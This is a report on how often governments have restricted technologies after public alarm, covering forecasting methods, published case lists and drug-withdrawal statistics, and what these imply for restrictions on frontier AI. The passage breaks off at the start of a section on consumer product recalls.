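# How often governments restrict a technology after public alarm, and what that implies for frontier AI

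## What has to be defined before anything can be counted

After public alarm, governments have banned or suspended some technologies and left others alone. Forecasters use that record to judge how likely governments are to restrict frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. They collect past episodes of public alarm, count how many ended in a restriction, and take that share as a first estimate for frontier AI.

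Alarm about AI is already widespread. *Half the public wants to pause AI* (Ibrahim, 2026) discusses a September poll in which half of US adults wanted to pause advanced AI. In December 2026, a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, put a 19% chance on "deliberate pacing" delaying a milestone of very advanced AI by a year or more, as Oscar reported in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. The panel gave separate estimates for pacing mandated by the US government and for pacing of any kind. The second category would include companies slowing down voluntarily, without any government restriction.

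The standard argument for starting from past cases comes from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they separated case data, which concern the particular problem, from base-rate data, which concern how similar problems turned out. People lean on case data even when they have little of it. Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to treat the problem as one of many, which Kahneman later called the outside view. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he described a team that expected to finish writing a school textbook in about two years. One member, asked about comparable teams, recalled that some 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight. Kahneman called the accuracy of that forecast a fluke but defended the method on general grounds, provided that the forecaster has chosen the comparison group properly.

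Planners have since applied the method to the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail, according to Collins in *The outside view*. A railway can be compared with many similar projects whose costs are recorded, but it is much less obvious that a scare about a medicine is comparable to a scare about an AI model. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that some problems are "essentially unique", such as predicting the date of a cure for leukaemia, and one objection to any base rate for frontier AI is that it is one of these problems. But Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) observed in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers are strongly inclined to think their problem unique whether or not it is. Where past cases do exist, Kahneman and Tversky advised in 1977 placing the forecast between the group's average and one's impression of the case, and closer to the average the less predictable such cases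 have been.

### Alarms, restrictions and levels

In this report, public alarm means a period when news coverage, campaigns or polls show wide concern that a technology is harmful. A restriction is a binding government act that bans some uses of a technology, withdraws a product or halts the technology entirely. A moratorium is a halt meant to be temporary; it is "de facto" when the activity stops without a legal ban. The reference class is the group of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred within a stated time.

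This report counts voluntary pauses and commercial failures separately from government restrictions, even when public alarm caused them. Metaculus, a site that pools its users' probability estimates, has a question about a pause by the companies themselves, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024). In June 2025, forecasters gave this a 2.5% probability. Because that estimate is about corporate behaviour, it cannot be used as a forecast about governments.

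Government acts differ widely in force, so each needs a severity level. The highest level covers bans on whole technologies, such as the century-long ban on guns in Shogun Japan, an example from *The Futility of Prohibition*.

| Level | Government act | Example | Restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information duty | US law requires health warnings on cigarette packets | No |
| 2 | Approval or licence | A company needs a regulator's approval before it sells a new medicine | No |
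| 3 | Ban on some uses or users | San Francisco barred city departments from using facial recognition in 2019 | Yes |
| 4 | Withdrawal or suspension of a product | US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 | Yes |
| 5 | Halt to a whole technology | Shogun Japan outlawed the gun | Yes |

The line between levels 2 and 3 is a convention, since a licence that the regulator never grants works as a ban. A count still needs such a line, because the word "ban" says little about how much a measure restricts. In *An anatomy of digital technology bans*, Iglesias Keller and Appelman (2026) found that digital measures called bans "rarely amount to complete prohibitions". They sorted the arguments for these measures into three types: geopolitical measures, protection of vulnerable populations, and bans in the public interest. Their typology gives no frequencies, but it shows that a count of "bans"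 taken from headlines would mix rules for one group of users with complete prohibitions of a technology.

People who call for bans often want something partial too. A researcher writing for the University of Michigan School of Information proposed bans and moratoriums on emerging technologies that "need not be permanent or absolute". Even the halt to frontier AI development that *The Closing Window* (2026) describes would be partial. Governments would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and prohibit training above set amounts of computation, but companies could keep running the models they already had. The plan would be at level 5 for training new frontier models, yet most people who use AI might notice nothing for some time.

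Georgetown Law (2025) described remedies for harms from technology that range from data-deletion orders to outright bans on technologies, practices or individual executives. Barring an executive punishes a firm but leaves its product on the market, so this report does not count it as a restriction.

### Four choices behind every rate

Any base rate depends on which alarms are listed, which acts count, which government has to act, and within how many years. In an invented list of twenty alarms, governments did nothing within ten years in six cases. Their strongest act was a label or a licence in six, a ban on some uses in four, the withdrawal of a product in three, and a halt in one. Counting every act gives a base rate of 70%. Counting only partial bans, withdrawals and halts gives 40%, and counting only halts gives 5%. Adding twenty smaller scares that led to no government act would lower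 the 40% to 20%.

The choice of which alarms to count is the hardest for outsiders to check, because a finished list doesn't show which ones were left out. The compiler has to set a threshold of public concern and apply it before looking at what governments did. Building the list from known bans is an error called selection on the outcome, and it produces a rate near 100% whatever the true rate is.

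Forecasting questions about AI show how a number can change depending on which acts count. On Manifold, a site where users bet play money, *Will a country ban advanced AI systems before 2027?* excludes licensing requirements and stood at 20% in May 2026. *Will any country officially ban or heavily restrict* has the same deadline but also counts requirements severe enough to prevent widespread commercial use, and it stood at 32%. The broader question has the higher price, as one would expect, but with about five traders on the first and ten on the second, neither price is a reliable forecast. An earlier question, *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions*, went further and would have counted a permit requirement for large training runs as a "moratorium". It resolved to "no" in January 2025. If Washington had introduced such permits, Manifold would have recorded a moratorium, while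 the scale above would class them as a level 2 act and not as a restriction.

The definition has to specify what is restricted as well as how forceful the restriction is. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* would resolve yes after a single order against one model from either company, and in June 2026 its few traders put the probability at 40%.

All of those questions except the one on US training runs accept an act by any government. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* requires the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom to act together, or a smaller coalition to commit to enforcement against everyone else. It stood at 23% in March 2026, with a deadline at the end of 2033. Within a single country, the answer can also depend on which branch of government acts. RAND Forecasting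 Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* required a bill passed by both chambers of Congress, whereas the Manifold question on training runs accepted an executive order.

A milder restriction can be judged less likely than a stricter one when the two forecasts cover different governments. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) concerned approval of frontier AI deployment before 2028, a level 2 power, and 72 forecasters put it at 10% in August 2025. That is half the probability given to an outright ban somewhere in the world by an earlier date. The two questions had different forecasters, but they also differ in how many governments could produce a "yes". If ten governments each had an independent 5% chance of acting, the chance of at least one acting would be 40%. Governments copy one another, so their decisions are not fully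 independent and the chance would be lower than that.

A count needs a fixed period in which to look for restrictions, and a rule for when that period starts. It might start with the first scientific warning or with the first month of heavy news coverage, and the two can be far apart. If the period is ten years, an alarm that began two years ago cannot yet be counted as a case without a restriction, because one could still be imposed in the remaining eight.

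### From counts to probabilities

If k of n cases ended in restriction, the simplest estimate of the base rate is k/n. This works poorly when restrictions are rare. It gives zero for no restrictions in five cases and also for none in forty, although the longer record is much stronger evidence that the rate is low. Forecasters often use Laplace's rule of succession instead, which gives (k+1)/(n+2), as if the list had one more restriction and one more non-restriction. The estimate is then 1/7, or 14%, for none in five and 1/42, or 2.4%, for none in forty.

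Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, set out what the rule assumes. The cases are independent, each has the same unknown probability p of ending in a restriction, and before anyone looks at the record every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Bayes's theorem then weights each value of p by how well it fits the record, and the weighted average is

∫ p^(k+1) (1−p)^(n−k) dp ÷ ∫ p^k (1−p)^(n−k) dp = (k+1)/(n+2),

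where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

Neither assumption fits technologies well. One accident can push several governments to act, and a list that enters each country separately then counts the same event several times. The even spread over p distorts the estimate more when the list is short, because it puts the chance of a restriction at 50% before the first case. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* makes this objection about unprecedented events in general. In its example, applying the rule year by year from 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power, would have put the chance of a nuclear war in the following year at 50%. For an event that has not yet happened, the paper proposes using 1/(n+M+2) instead, with M chosen to give a sensible starting probability. If other knowledge suggests 5% for the first case, M is 18. After five cases without a restriction, the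 estimate is then 4% instead of 14%, so most of the 14% came from the starting assumption. After forty, it is 1.7% instead of 2.4%.

Laplace's rule suits someone who knows only the count. He applied it to about five thousand years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day, but he added that anyone who understood what regulates days and seasons should be far more confident.

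Comparing base rates over different periods also requires a common unit. The usual one is the hazard rate h, the chance per year that a government adopts a restriction, given that it has not done so yet. If h stays constant, the chance of no restriction within T years is (1−h)^T, so the chance of a restriction is 1−(1−h)^T. A hazard of 2% a year comes to 10% over five years, 18% over ten and 45% over thirty. Solving for h shows that similar percentages can imply very different hazards. Manifold's 23% for an international moratorium covered nearly eight years, which implies a hazard of about 3% a year, while the 20% for a national ban covered less than eight months, which implies roughly 30% a year.

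Assuming a constant hazard is a simplification, because the chance of a restriction may jump after a focusing event (a sudden, visible accident or disclosure that puts a risk on the political agenda) and fall back once attention fades.

Estimating h from a quiet period raises a version of Laplace's difficulty. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists with the same record of ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil give a corrected formula that does not depend on the unit of time. After a years without an event, the chance of none in the next b years is a/(a+b), so four quiet years imply an even chance of an event in the following four. They warn that the formula performs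 poorly when the observation period is short and there are other reasons to expect a long wait, and both may well be true of a young technology.

### One case, many classes

All these formulas take the list of cases as given. The logician John Venn, a critic of Laplace's rule, saw that the list is itself in doubt. A man of fifty may also have tuberculosis and come from a cold country. Each description puts him in a group with a different death rate, and nothing about him determines which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem arises under every main interpretation of probability, so a forecaster does not escape it by calling the number a degree of belief.

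Kahneman and Tversky treated the choice of comparison cases as a trade-off between number and similarity. A publisher predicting a novel's sales can look at all hardcover novels, which are numerous but very mixed, or at the author's earlier books, which resemble the new one but are few. The choice is harder for frontier AI because it fits several descriptions, each of which leads to a different set of past alarms. It is a digital product, it has military uses, and some very large companies depend on it.

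Reichenbach's advice can also mislead when combined with Laplace's rule. Suppose that none of forty alarms ended in a halt and that five of the forty concerned digital technologies. The rule gives a 2.4% chance of a halt based on all forty cases and 14% based on the five digital ones. The second estimate is higher because the forecaster left out thirty-five cases, even though nothing in the remaining five suggests a halt.

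Sometimes a different question makes the cases easier to compare. Kahneman and Tversky noted that development costs vary wildly between technologies, while the percentage by which projects exceed their budgets is more comparable. Likewise, the highest restriction level a government reached within ten years might be easier to compare between a medicine and a reactor than whether each was banned. Changing the question still leaves open which technologies belong in the reference class. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce this problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Frontier AI is an individual case, so the choice of class has to rest on an argument about whether the causes that moved governments in the older cases are also present in this one.

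## What existing lists of alarms and bans can and cannot show

Researchers have compiled several lists of alarming, banned or abandoned technologies. Whether a forecaster can take a base rate from one of them depends mainly on how the compilers found their cases. Some looked for technologies that somebody had stopped, so their lists leave out alarms that came to nothing. Others looked for scares first and then asked what followed. Their lists are much closer to what a base rate requires, though each has gaps.

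### Lists of bans and restraint

In *The Futility of Prohibition*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly reports that he searched for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the last 1,000 years and found about 40. He counted official bans on a specific technology by a nation, culture or religious group, and left out those by individuals and small localities. The list includes crossbows, bathtubs, blood transfusions and the internet. Kelly concluded that prohibitions are rare and have become shorter as technology has sped up.

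Kelly's count of forty prohibitions in 1,000 years averages one every 25 years, but it does not show what share of alarming technologies were banned. That base rate would be 10% if 400 technologies caused alarm over those centuries, and 1% if 4,000 did. Kelly's definition also admits bans by religious authorities, which are not government acts, and many of the early bans had economic motives. France, for example, outlawed the manufacture of machine-made cotton fabric because it hurt household businesses in the countryside. Whether that case belongs in a count of alarms depends on whether the loss of a livelihood counts as a harm.

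Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has a longer, preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment. Maas said many of them still needed much more analysis. The list includes ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well each case would transfer to advanced AI, which Maas describes as subjective.

Most of the examples in Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) have little to do with public alarm. Weavers went without the flying shuttle until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early relative of the internet. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had considered or begun, but a government can drop its own weapons programme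 without banning anything. Maas wrote that restraint seemed to reflect genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure only "in a few cases".

Kelly and Maas both include the Japanese ban on guns, but Kelly says it lasted a century and Maas says 250 years. So even on a famous case, they disagree about a fact that anyone coding the data would need.

Maas suspects that the list is too short. Projects that somebody considered and dropped leave few records, while new weapons and failed arms control treaties are easy to remember. Observers may also assume in hindsight that a dropped project would never have worked. This argument is good when applied to secret military programmes, but weaker when applied to restrictions that follow public alarm, because a binding government act normally leaves a public record. Among public alarms, the cases most likely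 to be missing are those where newspapers reported a danger and the government did nothing.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations, in which someone could have expected large gains from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. According to the group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers brainstorm, ask other people and search written work, then choose a "promising potential example" to study. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. It also lists eleven plausible cases that the group has not investigated, including airships, fracking in some countries, and the dietary rules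 of most human cultures.

The selection method guaranteed that someone resisted the technology in all three investigated cases. On the five-level scale of government acts, only nuclear power clearly involves restrictions, such as Germany's 2011 decision to shut down its reactors. For geoengineering, AI Impacts points to opposition from scientists and environmental groups, which inhibits experiments. For vaccine trials, it points to research ethics boards, whose reviews are a form of approval (level 2).

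AI Impacts asked under what circumstances concern about harm to others can overcome a large incentive, not how often it does. A single well-documented case is enough to show that this can happen, and looking for successes is a sensible way to find one. The length of such a list, however, does not show how often it happens. Kelly took 40 cases to mean that prohibition hardly ever occurs, while Maas took about 160 to mean that restraint is more common than people assume. Adding more cases of the same kind cannot settle this disagreement, because that requires information about technologies that went ahead despite alarm.

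### How uneven recall changes the rate

Selection on the outcome can bias a list even when its compiler tries to include alarms that led to nothing, because those alarms are harder to find than bans. Suppose that 200 technologies caused public alarm and governments restricted 20 of them, a true base rate of 10%. A researcher compiling a list from books, searches and conversations finds 18 of the 20 restricted technologies but only 18 of the other 180. Half of the 36 entries are then restrictions, so the apparent base rate is 50%, even though every entry is accurate.

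The size of the error follows from a short formula. Let a be the share of restricted technologies that reach the list and b the share of unrestricted ones. Then

apparent odds of restriction = true odds × a/b.

In the example, a is 90% and b is 10%, so the list multiplies the odds of restriction by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. If the researcher had found 54 of the 180 unrestricted alarms, the apparent rate would have been 25%. If the researcher had found 162, or 90%, the list would have shown the correct rate of 10%. An incomplete list therefore still gives the correct rate if it misses the same share of restricted and unrestricted alarms.

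Applied in reverse, the formula shows that a list with 50% restrictions is consistent with very different true rates: 50% if the compiler was equally likely to find restricted and unrestricted cases, 25% if restricted cases were three times as likely to be found, and 10% if they were nine times as likely. Collecting ten times as many cases in the same way would not narrow this range. The list would still show 50%, but the result would look more reliable.

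Knowing a and b would let a researcher correct the estimate by weighting each entry by the number of cases it represents. The 18 restricted technologies would represent 20, the 18 unrestricted ones would represent 180, and the estimate would return to 10%. A researcher could estimate the two shares by drawing alarms at random from old newspapers, recording what governments did about each, and checking which are on the list.

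### Lawless and Mazur: starting from the news

Edward Lawless's *Technology and Social Shock* (1977) came close to the right starting point, which is a list of public alarms that includes cases whether or not a government acted. Lawless's team identified more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news reports about a technology had concerned or alarmed part of the public. The team excluded routine transport accidents and industrial fires, mine disasters and other dangers at work, and problems of government security, except for the deaths of sheep near the US Army's Dugway test site in Utah.

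The team then cut the list to 45 cases for detailed study. It wanted a representative set but didn't follow any specific criteria closely. Calculating a base rate from the case studies would require coding each one by the strongest government action and its date, and even then the result would apply with confidence only to those 45. Suppose governments had restricted 20 of them, or 44%. The rate across 200 episodes could then be anywhere from 10%, if governments had restricted none of the other 155, to 88%, if they had restricted all of them. If the 45 had been drawn at random, the same result would have narrowed the plausible range to about 30% to 60%.

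A generation later, the sociologist Allan Mazur re-examined 31 of Lawless's cases, all from 1948 to 1971, in *True Warnings and False Alarms*. The delay was deliberate, because scientists had by then learned much more about the suspected hazards. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to a review of the book in the magazine *Resources*.

Valid warnings usually differed from mistaken ones from the start. They came more often from normal research at a recognised scientific institution, while mistaken ones came more often from a government agent or an advocacy group. Valid warnings were also more likely to appear when the news was not already full of other health threats. Neither the amount of coverage nor efforts by journalists or their sources to increase it distinguished the two groups. One important exception was Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT in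 *Silent Spring*. She wrote as a journalist and citizen, not as a scientist at a research institution, and her readers remembered two recent scares, a false one about cranberries treated with weedkiller and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

Mazur's 18 out of 31, or 58%, is the share of warnings in which the hazard was real, not the share on which governments acted. Governments usually have to decide before anyone knows whether a hazard is real, and they can act on a mistaken warning or ignore a correct one. US regulators required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, and scientists later concluded that it did not have this effect in people. The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine caused autism was also mistaken, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. To forecast whether governments will restrict frontier AI,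 we need to know how often they acted on warnings, whether or not the warnings proved correct.

Lawless's material also leaves out warnings that never became news. A reviewer for *Choice*, quoted on the publisher's page for Mazur's book, observed that no comparable study existed of warnings that were "unheeded, unhyped, and later proved true". This gap is serious for research on how well societies detect danger. It matters less for a base rate of restriction after public alarm, because a warning that few people heard did not cause public alarm.

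### Hansen and Tickner: complaints about over-regulation

The largest case list with a published classification is in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner. Critics of precautionary regulation say that it leads governments to restrict harmless things. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies in which officials had failed to act on early warnings. Its editors had also invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but no suitable examples emerged. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched for such cases themselves, in a chapter for a later volume.

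Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They assembled 88 alleged cases, most of them from a few books. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95% on a scale from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change) that the risk did not exist. For that evidence, they relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, and otherwise on journal articles.

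A tally of their full list gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | What Hansen and Tickner concluded |
|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed |
| Real risk | 28 | The hazard exists and people or nature face exposure to it |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Someone raised an alarm and regulators took no action |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics dismissed one danger and overlooked others |
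| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Regulators acted and the suspected risk was not real |

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are "few and far between" compared with failures to act. Their figure of 4 in 88 supports a narrower claim, that critics of regulation often chose poor examples. It doesn't show how often precautionary regulation is mistaken, because the 88 cases are a sample of accusations rather than of precautionary regulations. The count of false positives also depends on how one treats the 32 cases in which the science is unresolved. If all 32 turned out to involve harmless things that governments had regulated, the count would rise to 36.

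The four accepted cases also show that "regulation" need not mean "restriction", since only one of them includes an act that could count as a restriction. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and about 40 million people received the vaccine. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture planned for farmers to plant more maize because it expected a plant disease, Southern corn leaf blight, to destroy much of the harvest. Neither measure banned anything, and the saccharin label of 1977 was an information duty (level 1). The exception is food irradiation, which kills germs in food with radiation. US regulators were slow to approve it and withdrew an earlier permission to irradiate canned bacon.

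The eleven unregulated alarms are the most useful part of the list for estimating a base rate. They include the MMR vaccine, coffee as a suspected cause of pancreatic cancer, fluoridated water, amalgam dental fillings, spermicides and the morning sickness drug Bendectin. They make up 12.5% of the 88 cases, but that does not show that governments acted on the other 87.5%.

That conclusion would be wrong, partly because each case has only one label. Hansen and Tickner sorted most cases by the state of the science, so an alarm that regulators ignored can also appear under "the jury is still out". Nuclear power in the United States is under "too narrow a definition of risk", but a footnote says it could also count as an unregulated alarm, because the moratorium on new plants after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident was only de facto. The unregulated-alarm label is also not fully reliable for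 the eleven cases that have it. One of them is Tris, a flame retardant in children's sleepwear, although the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned garments treated with it in 1977, before a court set the ban aside.

When governments did act, they often imposed only mild restrictions. In the late 1970s, US officials considered banning nitrites in cured meat after scientists found that nitrites could form carcinogens in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. The Department of Agriculture kept them legal and in 1978 required producers to use less and to add a compound that blocks the harmful reaction. Nitrites would therefore appear in a count of alarms that led to regulation but not in a count of bans.

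The way Hansen and Tickner found their cases lowers the share of unregulated alarms, because people who complain about over-regulation mostly cite things that governments regulated. The list includes eleven exceptions because some critics wrote about health scares in general. Five of them come from one book, *Facts Versus Fears*, which the American Council on Science and Health published in 1998. The share of all public alarms that led to no government act is therefore probably well above 12.5%, but it cannot be calculated from the list.

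Eight of the 88 cases cite Mazur or Lawless, and Hansen and Tickner classed two of those eight, Chemical Mace and laundry detergents, as unregulated alarms. This is weak evidence about how Lawless's episodes ended, and not an estimate, because these eight also entered the list as alleged cases of over-regulation.

### Cox's criticism

Hansen and two co-authors first published the classification in *Risk Analysis* in 2007, and Cox objected to it in the same journal that year. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) called it an excellent idea to test how often precaution targets things that are not problems, but rejected their method. Cox argued that they labelled uncertain risks as "real" on weak grounds, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Cox also objected that they took assumed exposures,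 such as children swallowing contaminated soil, as evidence that the feared risks from dioxin were real. Cox argued that criteria like these could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the search had found so few false positives.

Hansen and colleagues replied in the same issue. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that reading the scientific literature is somewhat subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently. They say they made their criteria as transparent as possible so that others could repeat the exercise, and that they remain confident in the main finding because there are so many cases.

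Having 88 cases does not answer Cox's criticism, because a criterion that is too generous would be applied to all of them. However, moving a case from "real risk" to "uncertain" would not make it a false positive, because the published definition requires strong evidence of no harm. The criticism therefore most weakens the claim that 28 of the risks were real, and it suggests that the total of four false positives is a minimum. It has little effect on the count of unregulated alarms, because whether a regulator acted is on public record and does not depend on how dangerous a substance such as dioxin is.

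### Hammitt and colleagues: a random sample of risks

Only one of these projects chose its cases at random. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) studied whether Europe or the United States regulates risks more strictly. Earlier writers had based their answers on a few prominent cases or a single industry, which Hammitt and colleagues considered "an invitation to bias and error".

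The researchers gathered 403 lists of risks from 252 sources, mostly academic work on how people perceive danger, which yielded 11,992 entries. They removed risks from other parts of the world and entries that no government could regulate, such as a friend not appreciating a gift. They then merged duplicates, which left 2,878 distinct risks, and drew 100 of these at random. They decided against starting from regulated risks, government publications or news coverage because those sources could miss dangers that worried people but that one of the two legal systems had not yet regulated.

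For each of the 100 risks and each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers independently judged whether Europe or the United States had stricter rules. A year scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers could not tell. The judgments were often difficult. For ozone in the air, for example, the European Union set a lower limit than the United States but allowed 26 breaches a year, while the United States allowed one.

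The scores measure relative strictness, so they cannot show how often risks were banned. A risk would score 0 throughout if both sides banned it in 1970 or if neither side ever regulated it. A +1 could mean that Europe banned a product that Americans could buy freely, or that Europe required a slightly larger warning label. Hammitt and colleagues also did not try to establish when each risk was first recognized, so their data cannot show how long a government took to respond. Many of the entries were never the subject of an alarm. Dangers at work formed the largest category, and the full list included police work as an entry.

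The researchers found no regulation in either place for 12 of the 100 risks, "possibly because these risks are unregulated in both polities". The similarity to the 12.5% of Hansen and Tickner's cases that were unregulated alarms is a coincidence. The 12% comes from a random sample of a broad list of risks, including familiar ones that governments have regulated for generations, while the 12.5% comes from a collection of complaints.

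The study is still useful here because it shows how a random sample can undercut a conclusion drawn from famous cases. According to a popular theory, the United States was more precautionary than Europe in the 1970s and early 1980s, and Europe then overtook it. In the random sample, the average difference between them over the whole period was close to zero and not statistically significant. There was a modest shift towards greater European strictness after about 1990. Between the first five years and the last five, the scores weighted for the researchers' confidence moved by 0.06 on a scale from −1 to +1, equivalent to 3 of the 100 risks switching from stricter American to stricter European rules. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14. The prominent cases behind the theory may well have been accurate, but they were not representative of the other risks.

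The sample is limited because Hammitt and colleagues drew it from a list they had built by following citations, and they searched only sources in English. They scored a tie when they lacked information, which may have made the two sides look more alike than they were. They recorded the rules governments announced but did not check whether anyone enforced them.

### How to draw a sound sample

A better dataset would combine Lawless's starting point, alarms in the news, with the random draw that Hammitt and colleagues used. The compiler would first fix a period, a country and a threshold, for instance at least 100 articles about the dangers of a technology within one year in a fixed set of newspapers. The search terms must describe danger, not government action, because searching for "ban" or "over-regulation" would again select cases by their outcome. Any threshold is arbitrary, so the compiler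 should also report the results for a lower and a higher one.

The compiler lists every alarm above the threshold, with the date it crossed. Reports about one drug should make a single entry, however many brands or side effects they cover. The compiler then draws cases at random and spends the same effort on each, since a coder who gives up early on an obscure scare will tend to record that nothing happened. Two people should independently code the level and date of the strongest government act in each case, and mark any missing information as missing.

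A sample limited to alarms at least ten years old could not yet include those about chatbots or image generators. Using hazard rates avoids some of this loss, because a three-year-old alarm that has not led to a restriction still contributes three years of evidence.

Hammitt and colleagues needed about a year for a full-time researcher and six part-time assistants to build their list, and another year for two full-time researchers to score 100 cases. Even 100 cases would leave considerable uncertainty. If 10 of them ended in a restriction, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the sample) would run from about 5% to 18%. Splitting the sample into five groups of 20, to estimate separate rates for drugs, reactors and digital products, would make each estimate much less precise, since 2 restrictions in 20 cases fit any true rate from about 1% to 32%. Even if none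 of the 100 alarms had led to a halt of a whole technology, the true rate of such halts could be nearly 4%.

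## Medicines, consumer products and chemicals

No random sample of public alarms exists yet, but some regulators keep complete records of the products they oversee. A researcher can use these records to count how many of the medicines a regulator approved in a given decade later left the market. That count is not skewed toward memorable cases, because it includes medicines that nobody complained about. However, it gives the share of medicines that left the market, rather than the share of public alarms that led to restrictions.

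Regulators also differ in standing authority, the legal power to stop a product without a new law. A medicines or aviation regulator can act within days. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had the power to ban chemicals since 1976 but could hardly use it for the first forty years.

### Medicines

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah, Aminawung et al., 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. By February 2017, there had been 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals, affecting 71 of the drugs (32%). The three withdrawals amount to 1.4% of the drugs, or roughly 0.1% per year.

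Nearly everything the FDA did was therefore at level 1, providing information. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* repeats an estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or leaving the market within 25 years. That figure also combines warnings with withdrawals, so it overstates how often regulators restrict drugs. However, Downing and colleagues did not count limits on who may prescribe or receive a drug, which would be level 3, so the rate for all restrictions is probably somewhat above 1.4%.

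The three withdrawn drugs were the painkiller valdecoxib, the bowel medicine tegaserod and the psoriasis treatment efalizumab. In each case the manufacturer took the drug off the market after requests or warnings from the FDA, without a formal order, so the withdrawals are not clearly government acts. If only binding orders count, the total is zero out of 222.

*US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) attributes 78 of the 166 drug removals from the US market between 1955 and 2026 to the FDA and 88 to manufacturers. Some of the manufacturers' removals had nothing to do with safety. For instance, the maker of the anaesthetic thiopental stopped selling it because US prisons used it in executions. The FDA count is not fully reliable either, since it includes the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), which Merck itself withdrew in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.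 A count strictly limited to government acts would leave out this case, one of the best-known drug scandals of recent decades.

Studies of other groups of drugs give somewhat higher rates. In *How safe are new drugs?*, Lexchin (2014) found that 22 of the 528 new drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009 (4.2%) had been withdrawn by October 2013. Lexchin also cited earlier research that found 16 withdrawals among 548 US drugs from 1975 to 1999 (2.9%) and 16 among 289 drugs approved in the European Union from 1999 to 2009 (5.5%). The difference between the two US figures could be due to chance. The Canadian total slightly overstates withdrawals for safety, because it includes two drugs withdrawn for lack of benefit and one withdrawn over the conduct of its trials.

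The Canadian rate stayed between 3.9% and 4.4% for every five-year group of approvals, although in 2002 the government reorganised its monitoring of drugs on the market and spent more on it. Half of the 22 withdrawn drugs had received no serious safety warning beforehand, so Canadian regulators did not always move up the scale one step at a time.

Safety withdrawals were uncommon even among drugs approved early on preliminary evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way between 2011 and 2020. Thirty-six later had some safety action, usually a new warning. Eleven left the market, only two of them for safety reasons.

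Each of these rates covers a single market. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched the world literature for medicines that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn anywhere between 1953 and 2013. Of the 462 they found, 43 (9%) were withdrawn worldwide and 179 (39%) in only one country. Because the list contains only withdrawn medicines, it can't show how often medicines are withdrawn, but it does show how far countries differ, even though a medicine has the same chemistry everywhere and regulators can read the same studies.

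### Recalls and bans of consumer products

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees about 10,000 types of products, from cribs to lawn mowers. Unlike the FDA, it generally does not approve products before they go on sale, so much of its work concerns goods that people already own. *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018), a Congressional Research Service report, explains how a recall works.

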